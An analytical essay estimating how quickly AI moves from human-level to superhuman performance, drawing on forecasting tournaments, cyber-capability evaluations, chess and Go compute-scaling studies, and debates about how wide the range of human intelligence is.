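Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which a team of ten AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters predict the same events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The professionals are proven forecasters, so the tournaments test AI against people much closer to the top of the human range than ARC-AGI-3 does. Each team's forecast combines its members' predictions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

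| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The bots seemed to make no progress over the first four seasons, or even to fall further behind, but the results are noisy because each season had only about a hundred questions. Metaculus thinks the true gap could have been around 15 points throughout that period. The gap shrank by too much after spring 2025 for the change to be noise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval was −28.6 to −11.4 that season and −4.9 to 2.4 a year later.

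The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 was statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

ForecastBench compares AI with the public and with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predictions. By October 2025, the best models were ahead of the median member of the public but still behind the superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best model of October 2025 was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February, so AI probably took between one and two years to go from the public's level to the superforecasters'.

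It is hard to predict whether AI will now pull far ahead of the best human forecasters, and forecasting scores may not show it if it does. Chance limits even a perfect forecaster's score, because an event with a 70 per cent probability will fail to happen about three times in ten. Nobody knows how close the best people already are to that limit. If they are very close, a vastly superhuman forecaster would barely outscore them.

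### Attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into computer systems. In 2024 the best models could barely complete tasks meant for beginners, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. AI went from barely completing beginner tasks to completing most expert ones in about two years.

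Each of those tasks tests a single skill. AISI also simulates whole company networks, which an attacker has to take over step by step. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. A newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

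AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models took over this network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 less than two months later, in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

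The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Taking over the network also doesn't show how a model's ability compares with people's, since an expert team with enough time might have done it too. If models take over a network every time, the test can't measure how far their ability exceeds what the network required.

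### Have crossing times become shorter?

AI seems to have progressed faster in recent years. It took decades to go from beginner to the top in the older games, whereas general-purpose models went from the level of an average person to that of an expert on technical tests in about three years, and from beginner to expert tasks in cybersecurity in about two. The ARC tests show a similar trend. The winning entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the tasks, and AI did not match the average crowd worker's 77 per cent until late 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading model scored 3 per cent on the harder second version in May 2025. By that December the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6 per cent, and in September 2026 GPT-6 scored 95 per cent. AI took about six months to beat the third version on the adapted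 setup.

But part of this trend comes from how people choose tests. Researchers look for tasks that AI can't do yet but might do soon, because a test is of little use if every model scores zero on it for ten years or if every model already passes it. Such tasks tend to have short crossing times. Chess and Go were popular long before computers existed, and programmers had to start from nothing. Researchers don't pick household chores or management jobs as benchmarks just because AI is about to master them, and these slower skills could determine when AGI arrives.

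More computing power and money probably explain much of the rest. Genewein and colleagues use a factor of 1.5 a year for cheaper hardware, which multiplies computing power by about 5,000 over the 21 years of the shorter chess interval. At their estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, AI now gets the same increase in under four years, and the 49-year interval would shrink to between eight and nine. The comparison is rough because it leaves out improvements in chess software, which would make the converted intervals longer, and assumes that a given increase in compute produces as much progress in one field as in another. Still, the results are in the same range as the five years that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab forecasts from average human to top performer.

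If compute and money are the explanation, the short crossing times will last only as long as spending keeps growing. *METR Time Horizons* discusses this for another measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length had been doubling about every seven months, but in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half. One possible cause is rapid growth in the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. According to the essay, that growth probably could not continue for much more than another year. If the old pace then returned, AI could still do tasks about ten times as long as it could have without the two fast years.

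## Experiments on what made chess and Go programs stronger

If growth in computing power explains much of the recent speed-up, it would be better to apply the chess interval to general AI in terms of computing power than in years. The interval would then be the increase in computing power, or the equivalent improvement in software, that it took to get from one level of play to another. Researchers can measure this in chess because many old programs still run and can play against new ones.

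### How an engine turns speed into strength

A classical chess engine searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the position at the end of each one by giving it a score. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish 8 did both. Stockfish scored a position by adding up features that people had chosen, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight. It then chose its move by working backwards from these scores, on the assumption that each side would always play its best move.

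If each side always has ten possible moves, looking four half-moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Engines reduce the work with alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it is worse than a move already examined. At its best, pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so in this best case each extra half-move multiplies the work by about six.

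If every half-move multiplies the number of positions by b, a search of N positions reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

If each extra half-move multiplies the number of positions to search by six, a computer ten times as fast can look about 1.3 half-moves further ahead, whether it goes from a thousand positions to ten thousand or from a billion to ten billion.

Ken Thompson, who helped design Belle, measured how much the extra depth improved its play. He had copies of Belle that searched to different depths play each other in twenty-game matches. The copy that searched three half-moves ahead scored four points out of twenty against the copy that searched four ahead. The figure of 200 rating points per half-move comes from these matches. It implies that a tenfold increase in speed adds about 260 points, which would explain the steady rise in ratings.

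But extra depth is worth less when an engine already looks far ahead. Ernst Heinz had the program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths of 5 to 12 half-moves, with one side usually looking one half-move further than the other. The deeper-searching side's advantage shrank as both sides searched deeper, and Heinz had enough games to establish this with 95 per cent confidence. Faster computers alone would therefore probably have made ratings rise more and more slowly, so better software must have helped to keep the rise steady.

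### New engines on old computers

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by an experimenter who posts as hippke, tested how much chess software had improved. Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine, had it play 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older engines, and matched the limits to the speeds of processors from different years. At the speed of a 1997 home computer, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,000, well above Kasparov's 2850. It fell to Kasparov's level only at the speed of a 486 processor from 1994. Deep Blue had needed 480 special-purpose chips to reach that level.

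hippke estimated that modern software was worth about ten years of progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of computing power. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.) That comparison is with the desktop engines of the time.

In *A closer look at chess scalings*, hippke repeated the test and published the rating after each halving of computing power. The gains from extra computing power turned out to be very uneven:

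| Positions per move | Stockfish 8's rating | Points lost per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | about 80 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | about 335 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | about 750 |

Some of this pattern may be specific to Stockfish. Another engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining strength at a good rate up to about four million positions per move, whereas Stockfish's gains began to shrink at around one million. Strong engines also draw with each other often, which narrows the differences between their ratings.

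The date of 1994 is uncertain, and we probably can't be more exact than the mid-1990s. In the second test, which used measured speeds of real home computers, hippke put Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level in 1997. Yet one of those computers, a Pentium from 1995, examined 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds allowed per move. That is enough for a rating just below 3,000. hippke warns that matching speeds to years this far back could be wrong by "a factor of a few". The old machines also had less memory than the tests allowed.

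Nobody could have written Stockfish 8 in the mid-1990s, though, even if a computer of the time could have run it. Its developers relied on enormous numbers of test games, which they could run only because computers had become fast and cheap. The improvement in software was therefore partly due to faster hardware.

### Old engines on new computers

The reverse test, running an old engine on new hardware, is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first matched Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on the same computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. The gap was clearly huge, but this result can't establish its size, because even a player rated 1,100 Elo points lower would expect to score only the equivalent of one or two wins in 1,000 games.

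hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor in 2021 ran the program about eight times as fast as one in 2013. With eight times as much computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. It needed about 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on the CCRL list, but 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate it by matching versions against each other. hippke divided 189 by each of these figures and concluded that computing power explains 30 to 50 per cent of recent progress, with better software explaining the rest.

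This may overstate the contribution of faster computers. Both figures seem to compare the two versions on equal hardware. If so, the 379 or 631 points come from software alone, and faster computers add another 189. They would then account for between 23 and 33 per cent of the total gain. The games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less, and a single engine may not represent the field.

Paul Christiano had asked for these experiments, and offered prizes for them, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Christiano argued that the answer depends on the hardware because programmers write engines for the machines of their day. A new engine may beat an old one partly because it has better ideas and partly because it makes better use of a fast computer. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine might need only 1 per cent of the computing power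 to beat the old engine on the old computer, while the old engine might need 10,000 times as much power to compete on the new computer. Software would then have improved by a factor of 100 when measured on the old computer and 10,000 when measured on the new one. hippke's factor of 32 comes from modern hardware, so it includes some of this adaptation.

Go has a more extreme case. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the neural-network program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core, even with almost no search. Old Go programs couldn't reach that level on large clusters of computers, and buying enough hardware to make up for their weaker methods would have been unrealistically expensive.

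### Sixty years of computing power

Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, covered a much longer period, using the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, close to the 200 that Deep Blue's designers had assumed when planning the machine. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings.

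In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 rating points, almost the same as in chess. The fit was much looser than in chess, with computing power accounting for 49 per cent of the variation across 104 observations. But the comparison between the games supports measuring progress in computing power instead of years. The computing power used grew by 38 per cent a year in chess and doubled every year in Go, which is about twice as fast in orders of magnitude. Ratings also rose about twice as fast in Go, by 84 points a year compared with 38 in chess.

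The 88 per cent is probably consistent with hippke's finding that software accounted for at least half of the improvement, because computers and software improved together. A regression that includes only computing power also attributes to it the gains from better programs that arrived at the same time. The 242 points are therefore best read as the combined gain from a computer ten times as fast and the software that came with it.

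Thompson and colleagues rely on engineers' own tests, rather than the statistics, to show that computing power caused the gains. In these tests, the same program does better with more computing power. They concede that this evidence may be weaker for chess after 1997, when programs used cheaper computers and developers had less need to justify the expense.

### Learning from self-play

The neural-network programs of 2017 used computing power differently, with most of it going to learning before a match began. AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that beat its predecessor 89–11, learned Go without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability, p, for each move and an estimate, v, of who will win. At first the network's settings are random, so it plays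 random moves.

The program then plays against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result, π is the share of the search devoted to each move, and the sum runs over all the moves. (A further small term keeps the network's settings from growing too large.) The first part makes the network better at predicting winners, and the second makes its choices more like those of the search. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better examples for the next round.

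After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and reached a rating of 5185, compared with 3739 for the version that played Lee. Search still mattered a great deal, as the network from the second run had a rating of only 3055 without it.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess. It passed Stockfish 8 after four hours of training, then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against it. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but made up for the smaller search with much better judgement.

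The four hours aren't comparable with the 21 years, because they cover only one training run, with a finished method, on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. A single chip would have needed more than two years to play the same practice games. The method itself took much longer to develop. In the mid-1990s a program called NeuroChess already used a neural network to evaluate positions, but it won only 13 per cent of its games against an ordinary engine. Still, AlphaZero shows that a program can cross the whole range of human skill within hours once it has the right method and enough computing power.

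### What a tenfold increase buys near the top

Most kinds of work have no rating points, so a comparison with general AI needs another scale. It could use the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people in a field differ in ability. If ability follows a bell curve in a profession of two million people, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, and someone four above ranks about 63rd. The best person is almost five standard deviations above the median.

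Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied this scale to AlphaGo Zero in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. Between the 15th and 40th hours of a training run, the program's rating rose from about 2400, roughly that of the 1,000th-best human, to about 4000, somewhat above that of the best. This was a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations from slightly less than three times as much computing power. From this training curve, Greenblatt estimates a gain of two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing power.

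Greenblatt thinks the curve probably makes progress look too easy. A network's training settings change during a run, so halfway through it may be weaker than a network trained in a separate, shorter run. The larger network in the 40-day run also seems to have needed more computing power to reach the same ratings. If the program couldn't search while playing, Greenblatt thinks the gain might be closer to one standard deviation.

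For AI that already matches top humans, Greenblatt's own estimate, based mainly on language models, is an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and did about one standard deviation better on exams taken by people. OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, also improved by about one standard deviation at each step in competitive programming and mathematics. Each step probably used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

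Greenblatt raised the estimate slightly because of evidence from human brains. A brain 12 per cent larger goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and extending that relationship to a tenfold increase in size gives a gain of up to six standard deviations. Greenblatt gives this little weight because it extrapolates so far from small differences between people. The estimate of 1.2 also assumes that some of the extra effective compute goes into running three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast. Greenblatt describes the error bars as huge.

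Another estimate is more than twice as high. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the range of human IQ, from three standard deviations below the average to three above, spans nearly two orders of magnitude of training compute, or about three standard deviations per tenfold increase.

### Converting the chess interval into computing power

Nobody seems to have published a conversion of the chess interval into computing power, so the results here are rough calculations from separate estimates. A calculation from the general trend towards cheaper hardware gave under four years, and figures from chess itself are consistent with that.

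Moravec (1998) writes in *ROBOT* that the number of move sequences chess machines could explore grew ten-millionfold in about forty years. That is seven orders of magnitude, or an average of 0.175 a year, which comes to about 3.7 over the 21-year interval. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI developers add 3.7 orders of magnitude in about 3.7 years.

Both conversions leave out most of the improvement in chess software. One way to correct this is to include it. In hippke's test, hardware improved by a factor of eight in eight years and software by a factor of 32, so effective compute grew by a factor of 256, doubling every year. At that rate, it would grow by 6.3 orders of magnitude in 21 years, and AI developers would need a little over six years to match that growth. The other way is to leave better algorithms out of the AI figure too. Cheaper hardware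 and rising investment multiply AI's computing power by 3.75 a year, which also gives a little over six years.

The tenfold figure is uncertain. The factor of 1.5 for cheaper hardware has the best support, since that trend has lasted six decades. Investment has grown about 2.5-fold a year, but only for one decade. The factor of 3 for algorithms comes largely from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much computing power it took to match the best result of 2012. A newer estimate of the algorithmic factor for modern models is 6, which would raise the total to more than twentyfold a year.

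Converting software improvements into computing power also takes some judgement. For example, Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training compute an older model would have needed to match a newer one's test scores. On three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models improved scores by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, but the figure could differ for other tasks.

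Greenblatt's scale gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on chess. If the transition starts with AI two standard deviations above the median professional and ends three above the best human, it spans 5.5 standard deviations, because Greenblatt puts the few best researchers at about 4.5 above the median. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, that takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude. If the transition starts at the median professional instead, it spans 7.5 standard deviations and takes about 6.3 orders of magnitude.

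| Distance | Orders of magnitude | Years at tenfold growth | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 years of chess, Moravec's rate | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 21 years of chess, Thompson and colleagues' rate | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 21 years of chess, including software | 6.3 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 5.5 standard deviations at 1.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 7.5 standard deviations at 1.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
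| 5.5 standard deviations at 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The last column shows roughly what would happen if spending on computing power stopped growing while hardware and algorithms kept improving. Even then, none of these estimates comes close to two decades. They all assume steady growth, which physical and economic limits could interrupt, and they leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

### Where the conversion could fail

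A tenfold increase in chess search may not have the same effect as a tenfold increase in general AI, and its effect varies even within chess. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase, so rising 400 points above the best human would take 1.7 orders of magnitude more search. It would take five at the rate of 80 points that Stockfish 8 gained on the fastest machines. If returns in general AI shrink as sharply above the human level, the transition could take much longer than the table suggests.

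Classical chess engines also used extra computing power to search further before each move, whereas much of the growth in AI computing power goes into training, and the two may not improve performance equally. If a tenfold increase in training compute brought only half the benefit of a tenfold increase in search, the 3.7 orders of magnitude from Moravec's figures would become 7.4.

Returns vary between subjects too. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the gain was 1.9 standard deviations on a calculus exam but only 0.5 on the SAT, an American university admissions test. If every later step brought only half a standard deviation, crossing 5.5 standard deviations would take at least eleven steps, or between 11 and 16 orders of magnitude. At tenfold yearly growth, that would take more than a decade. One exam is weak evidence, but abilities that improve this slowly could determine how long the transition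 takes.

Chess also needed unusually little computing power. Moravec estimated that machines reached world-champion level with about 3 per cent of the processing power of a human brain, and expected them to match people at more common skills only as computers grew more powerful. AlphaZero's method was general, but as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Superintelligence would need to perform well across thousands of tasks, and we can't infer how much computing power that would take from the amount needed for one game.

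Genewein and colleagues leave open how ability will grow with effective compute. Exponential growth in effective compute would produce only steady progress if each equal gain in ability requires ten times as much of it, as was roughly true in chess, but exponential progress if ability grows in proportion to it.

Chess may also be a misleading example because researchers chose it for its long and consistent record. Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that such a record is a sign of unusually slow progress. The commenter wrote that chess programmers mostly accumulated small improvements, whereas for some other problems a single paper has cut the computing power needed by twenty orders of magnitude.

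## Arguments about how wide the range of human ability is

The length of the transition depends on how wide a range of ability AI has to cross, as well as how fast it improves. Premise 2 of the chess argument is that the range of general ability is at least as wide as the range of chess skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, argued that the range of human ability is tiny. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that the argument for this doesn't work, and that machines have usually crossed ranges of human ability slowly.

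### Einstein and the village idiot

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, contrasted two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because we deal only with other people. Yudkowsky drew a much longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end. He put the two humans far closer to each other than to the chimpanzee, because they have the same brain structures and differ at most by small genetic changes.

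If AI moves along this line at a roughly steady pace, it should pass from the village idiot to Einstein very quickly. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an AI that reaches the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. Superintelligence would follow soon after, because even an AI ten times as far ahead of Einstein as Einstein is ahead of the village idiot would have moved only a little further along the line.

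According to *My Childhood Role Model*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. The disagreement may be about what the line measures. Einstein and the village idiot are close together if it measures brain design, but far apart if it measures what they can achieve in physics. A forecast of AI needs a third quantity, which is how much work it takes to build a machine at each level.

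Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the similarity of human brains is very weak evidence about how much work it will take to move AI from the bottom of the human range to the top. Grace compares people to rocket cars of the same design, some of which reach hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl. If a slow car has a broken fuel tank, someone can fix it in an afternoon, because the car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs. An inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour has none of that design work and may be two centuries away from a fast car. Similarly, a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, but nobody expected AI to reach the level of a living person soon after matching a dead one.

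This reply shows only that the range could be wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that it is wide, based partly on the decades that programs took to cross the human range in board games and partly on differences between people. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. AI Impacts concedes that such gaps may partly come from training or from skills that have little to do with intelligence.

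Simpler abilities vary much less than achievement does. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed, and typically found a ratio of only two or three to one. These small differences could produce large differences in achievement if achievement depends on several abilities multiplied together. Someone 2.5 times as good as a colleague at each of five things that research requires would produce almost a hundred times as much. An AI that improved modestly at all five could then cross a wide range of achievement quickly, but one that improved at only four might not.

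### Alexander's explanations

Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until Grace's data seemed to contradict it. In his 2017 essay on Slate Star Codex, he tries to reconcile the two, considering explanations that lead to different predictions about AI.

Grace's own explanation is mutational load. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations and natural selection gradually removes them, so everyone carries some, but in different numbers. This would make people differ in intelligence no matter how hard it is to design a brain. If mutational load fully explains the spread among people, we can't use that spread to predict how quickly AI will cross the human range. Alexander objected that the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be immensely larger than the gap between that person and Einstein, so it remains odd that programs take decades to cross the smaller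 gap.

Perhaps the brain is badly suited to chess. It does complicated calculations whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. A poor chess player may be using very little of the brain's power, and a master much more. If so, AI should cross the human range slowly in artificial tasks such as chess, and quickly in tasks that the brain evolved for. Alexander thought that driving was evidence against this explanation. Driving relies on recognising objects and moving around them, which the brain evolved to do, yet self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

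Alexander also considered uneven ability. A self-driving car may have far better reflexes than any person but cope much worse with ice or animals on the road, and so average out near human level. If so, machines would stay near human level for a long time, and people and machines would do best together during that period, as they did in chess. Alexander found it surprising that such different strengths and weaknesses should so often average out within the human range. One commenter replied that people only hold contests against computers in tasks where both sides have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

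The last explanation is that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and humans are spread over most of the scale. Alexander imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach 20 and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein, more than 37 of them between the village idiot and Einstein. As weak support, Alexander mentions a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range of 450 is almost as large as the gap of 550 between the smallest of them and a large chimpanzee brain.

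This explanation fits the slow crossings best, but it suggests that the pace might change. If evolution made humans so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. Alexander compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

### Language models since GPT-4

If GPT-2 (2019) was roughly at chimpanzee level and GPT-4 (2023) was above the village idiot, AI crossed the larger gap in Yudkowsky's diagram in four years. The diagram seems to imply that AI should then have matched Einstein within another year, but it did not. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress that year had so far been somewhat faster than before but had involved no very large jumps, even though companies had trained several models with much more computing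 power than GPT-4.

Yudkowsky has partly acknowledged this. In an interview after GPT-4 came out, he said that AI was staying in a strange, near-human region for longer than he had expected. He explained that he had pictured the end point, where AI has every ability, rather than the stage where it has some but lacks others.

Still, AI has moved through the human range quickly in mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and models could solve hardly any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

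AI seems to have crossed the human range in mathematics in three years, much longer than a day but much shorter than the 21 years chess programs took. The earlier conversion into effective compute lets us roughly separate the width of the range from the speed of progress. At tenfold growth a year, three years is three orders of magnitude, compared with about 6.3 for chess if software counts. AI seems to have been about seven times as fast in mathematics, partly because it needed about half as many orders of magnitude and partly because effective compute grew more than three times as fast. The endpoints don't match well, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the range in mathematics was somewhat narrower than in chess and much wider than in Yudkowsky's diagram.

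The end of the interval is also disputable. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. If the human range includes those abilities, AI hasn't finished crossing it.

### Why imitation may stall near human level

Language models may stay near human level for a while because of how they learn. A model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. If the author made a mistake, the model gets a better score for predicting that mistake than for writing the right answer. This training gives a model many human abilities quickly, but does little to push it beyond them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that existing human knowledge is therefore a natural ceiling for learning by imitation.

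Training on human text doesn't strictly limit a model to human ability. A model learns from millions of authors, so it can know more than any of them and combine ideas that no single person has come across together. Some text is also harder to predict than to write. For example, a person can use a calculator to fill a page with long multiplications, but a model has to work out the answers to predict them.

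Human examples don't limit how good a system can become when it learns from experience it generates itself. When AlphaZero played itself, the rules of the game determined who won. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so it always had better games to learn from. Nothing in this process made human level a special point, and AlphaZero passed it within hours.

Developers now give language models something similar. After training models to imitate human text, they use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a computer can check, such as a correct proof or working code. This probably helps explain why models have improved so much at proofs. Nobody has an automatic test of whether a mathematical question is worth asking, which may be why models show less sign of progress on Ord's other abilities. If this is right, AI will pass through the human range quickly where it can easily check its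 own results, and more slowly where it depends on human judgement.

### Strengths first, weaknesses later

Uneven ability can also slow AI's progress through the last part of the human range. An AI far below human level at a job succeeds only on the parts that suit it, so its results depend on its strengths. Once it does most of the job well, its remaining failures come from its weaknesses, so improving its strengths further hardly helps.

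Suppose a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and an AI gets 18 of them right 99.9 per cent of the time but the other two only 70 per cent of the time. It would complete the project about 48 per cent of the time. Making the 18 strong steps perfect would raise that to just 49 per cent, while improving the two weak ones to 90 per cent would raise it to about 80 per cent. An AI like this could improve enormously on most tests without getting much better at the whole job.

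But chess engines became vastly superhuman while keeping some of their weaknesses. The clearest is the fortress, a position in which one side has far fewer pieces but the other can't break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* shows one that a beginner can see is a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to the point where the rules allow a draw, after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The neural-network engine Lc0 does no better. A commenter explained that fortresses are rare, and that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in test games, where detecting fortresses hasn't been worth the extra complexity.

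A weakness therefore delays superhuman results only if it comes up often or an opponent can exploit it. Top Go programs had blind spots that opponents could exploit in real games, and developers had to fix them. For general AI, the delay depends on what counts as superintelligence. If a system must be better than people at nearly everything, the date depends on its worst abilities. If it only has to outperform them at research or in a conflict, it may qualify while still making mistakes that a child wouldn't.

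*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such mistakes that Google researchers built. The test has 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

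The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Small error rates could explain a fall of this size. If a model has a 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right, and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89 per cent of the time, and a hundred in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Such errors matter much more in a long piece of work where nobody checks the steps than in answering a single question.

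Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Nearly everyone finds seeing easy, so this fits Alexander's idea that the brain is built for some tasks and not others. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models from the first half of 2026 had failed, so the scores exaggerate how often AI makes such mistakes in ordinary use.

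Some of these weaknesses are also disappearing. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, has a human baseline of 83.7 per cent, from nine people. Claude Fable scored 81.9 per cent, and SimpleBench's developers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues against ranking all minds on a single line from less to more intelligent. It concludes that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures don't by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. On this view, AI can't be properly placed on either Yudkowsky's diagram or Alexander's zoological IQ.

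### Would a brain-like design cross faster?

Byrnes doesn't expect language models ever to become superintelligent. Byrnes thinks the human brain shows that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers haven't yet found. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, seems to use more or less the same learning method throughout. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a small genome, and little evolutionary change separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet this one design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

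Once an AI of this kind does anything impressive that language models can't, Byrnes expects that getting it to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years. Byrnes's figure would mean at most about two years, and perhaps a week if a single training run took the AI all the way from that first impressive result to superintelligence. His estimate doesn't depend on AI improving itself. An AI that learns from its own experience has to reach human level without copying people, so Byrnes expects that any obstacle that could stop it above human level would have stopped it earlier. More artificial neurons and faster chips would then take it further.

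A rough calculation by AI Impacts gives some support to the idea that brains scale better than chess programs. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, whereas doubling the size of a human brain might add about 300. But like Greenblatt's estimate from brain size, the 300-point figure is a long extrapolation from ordinary differences between people, because doubling brain size means an increase of about seven standard deviations.

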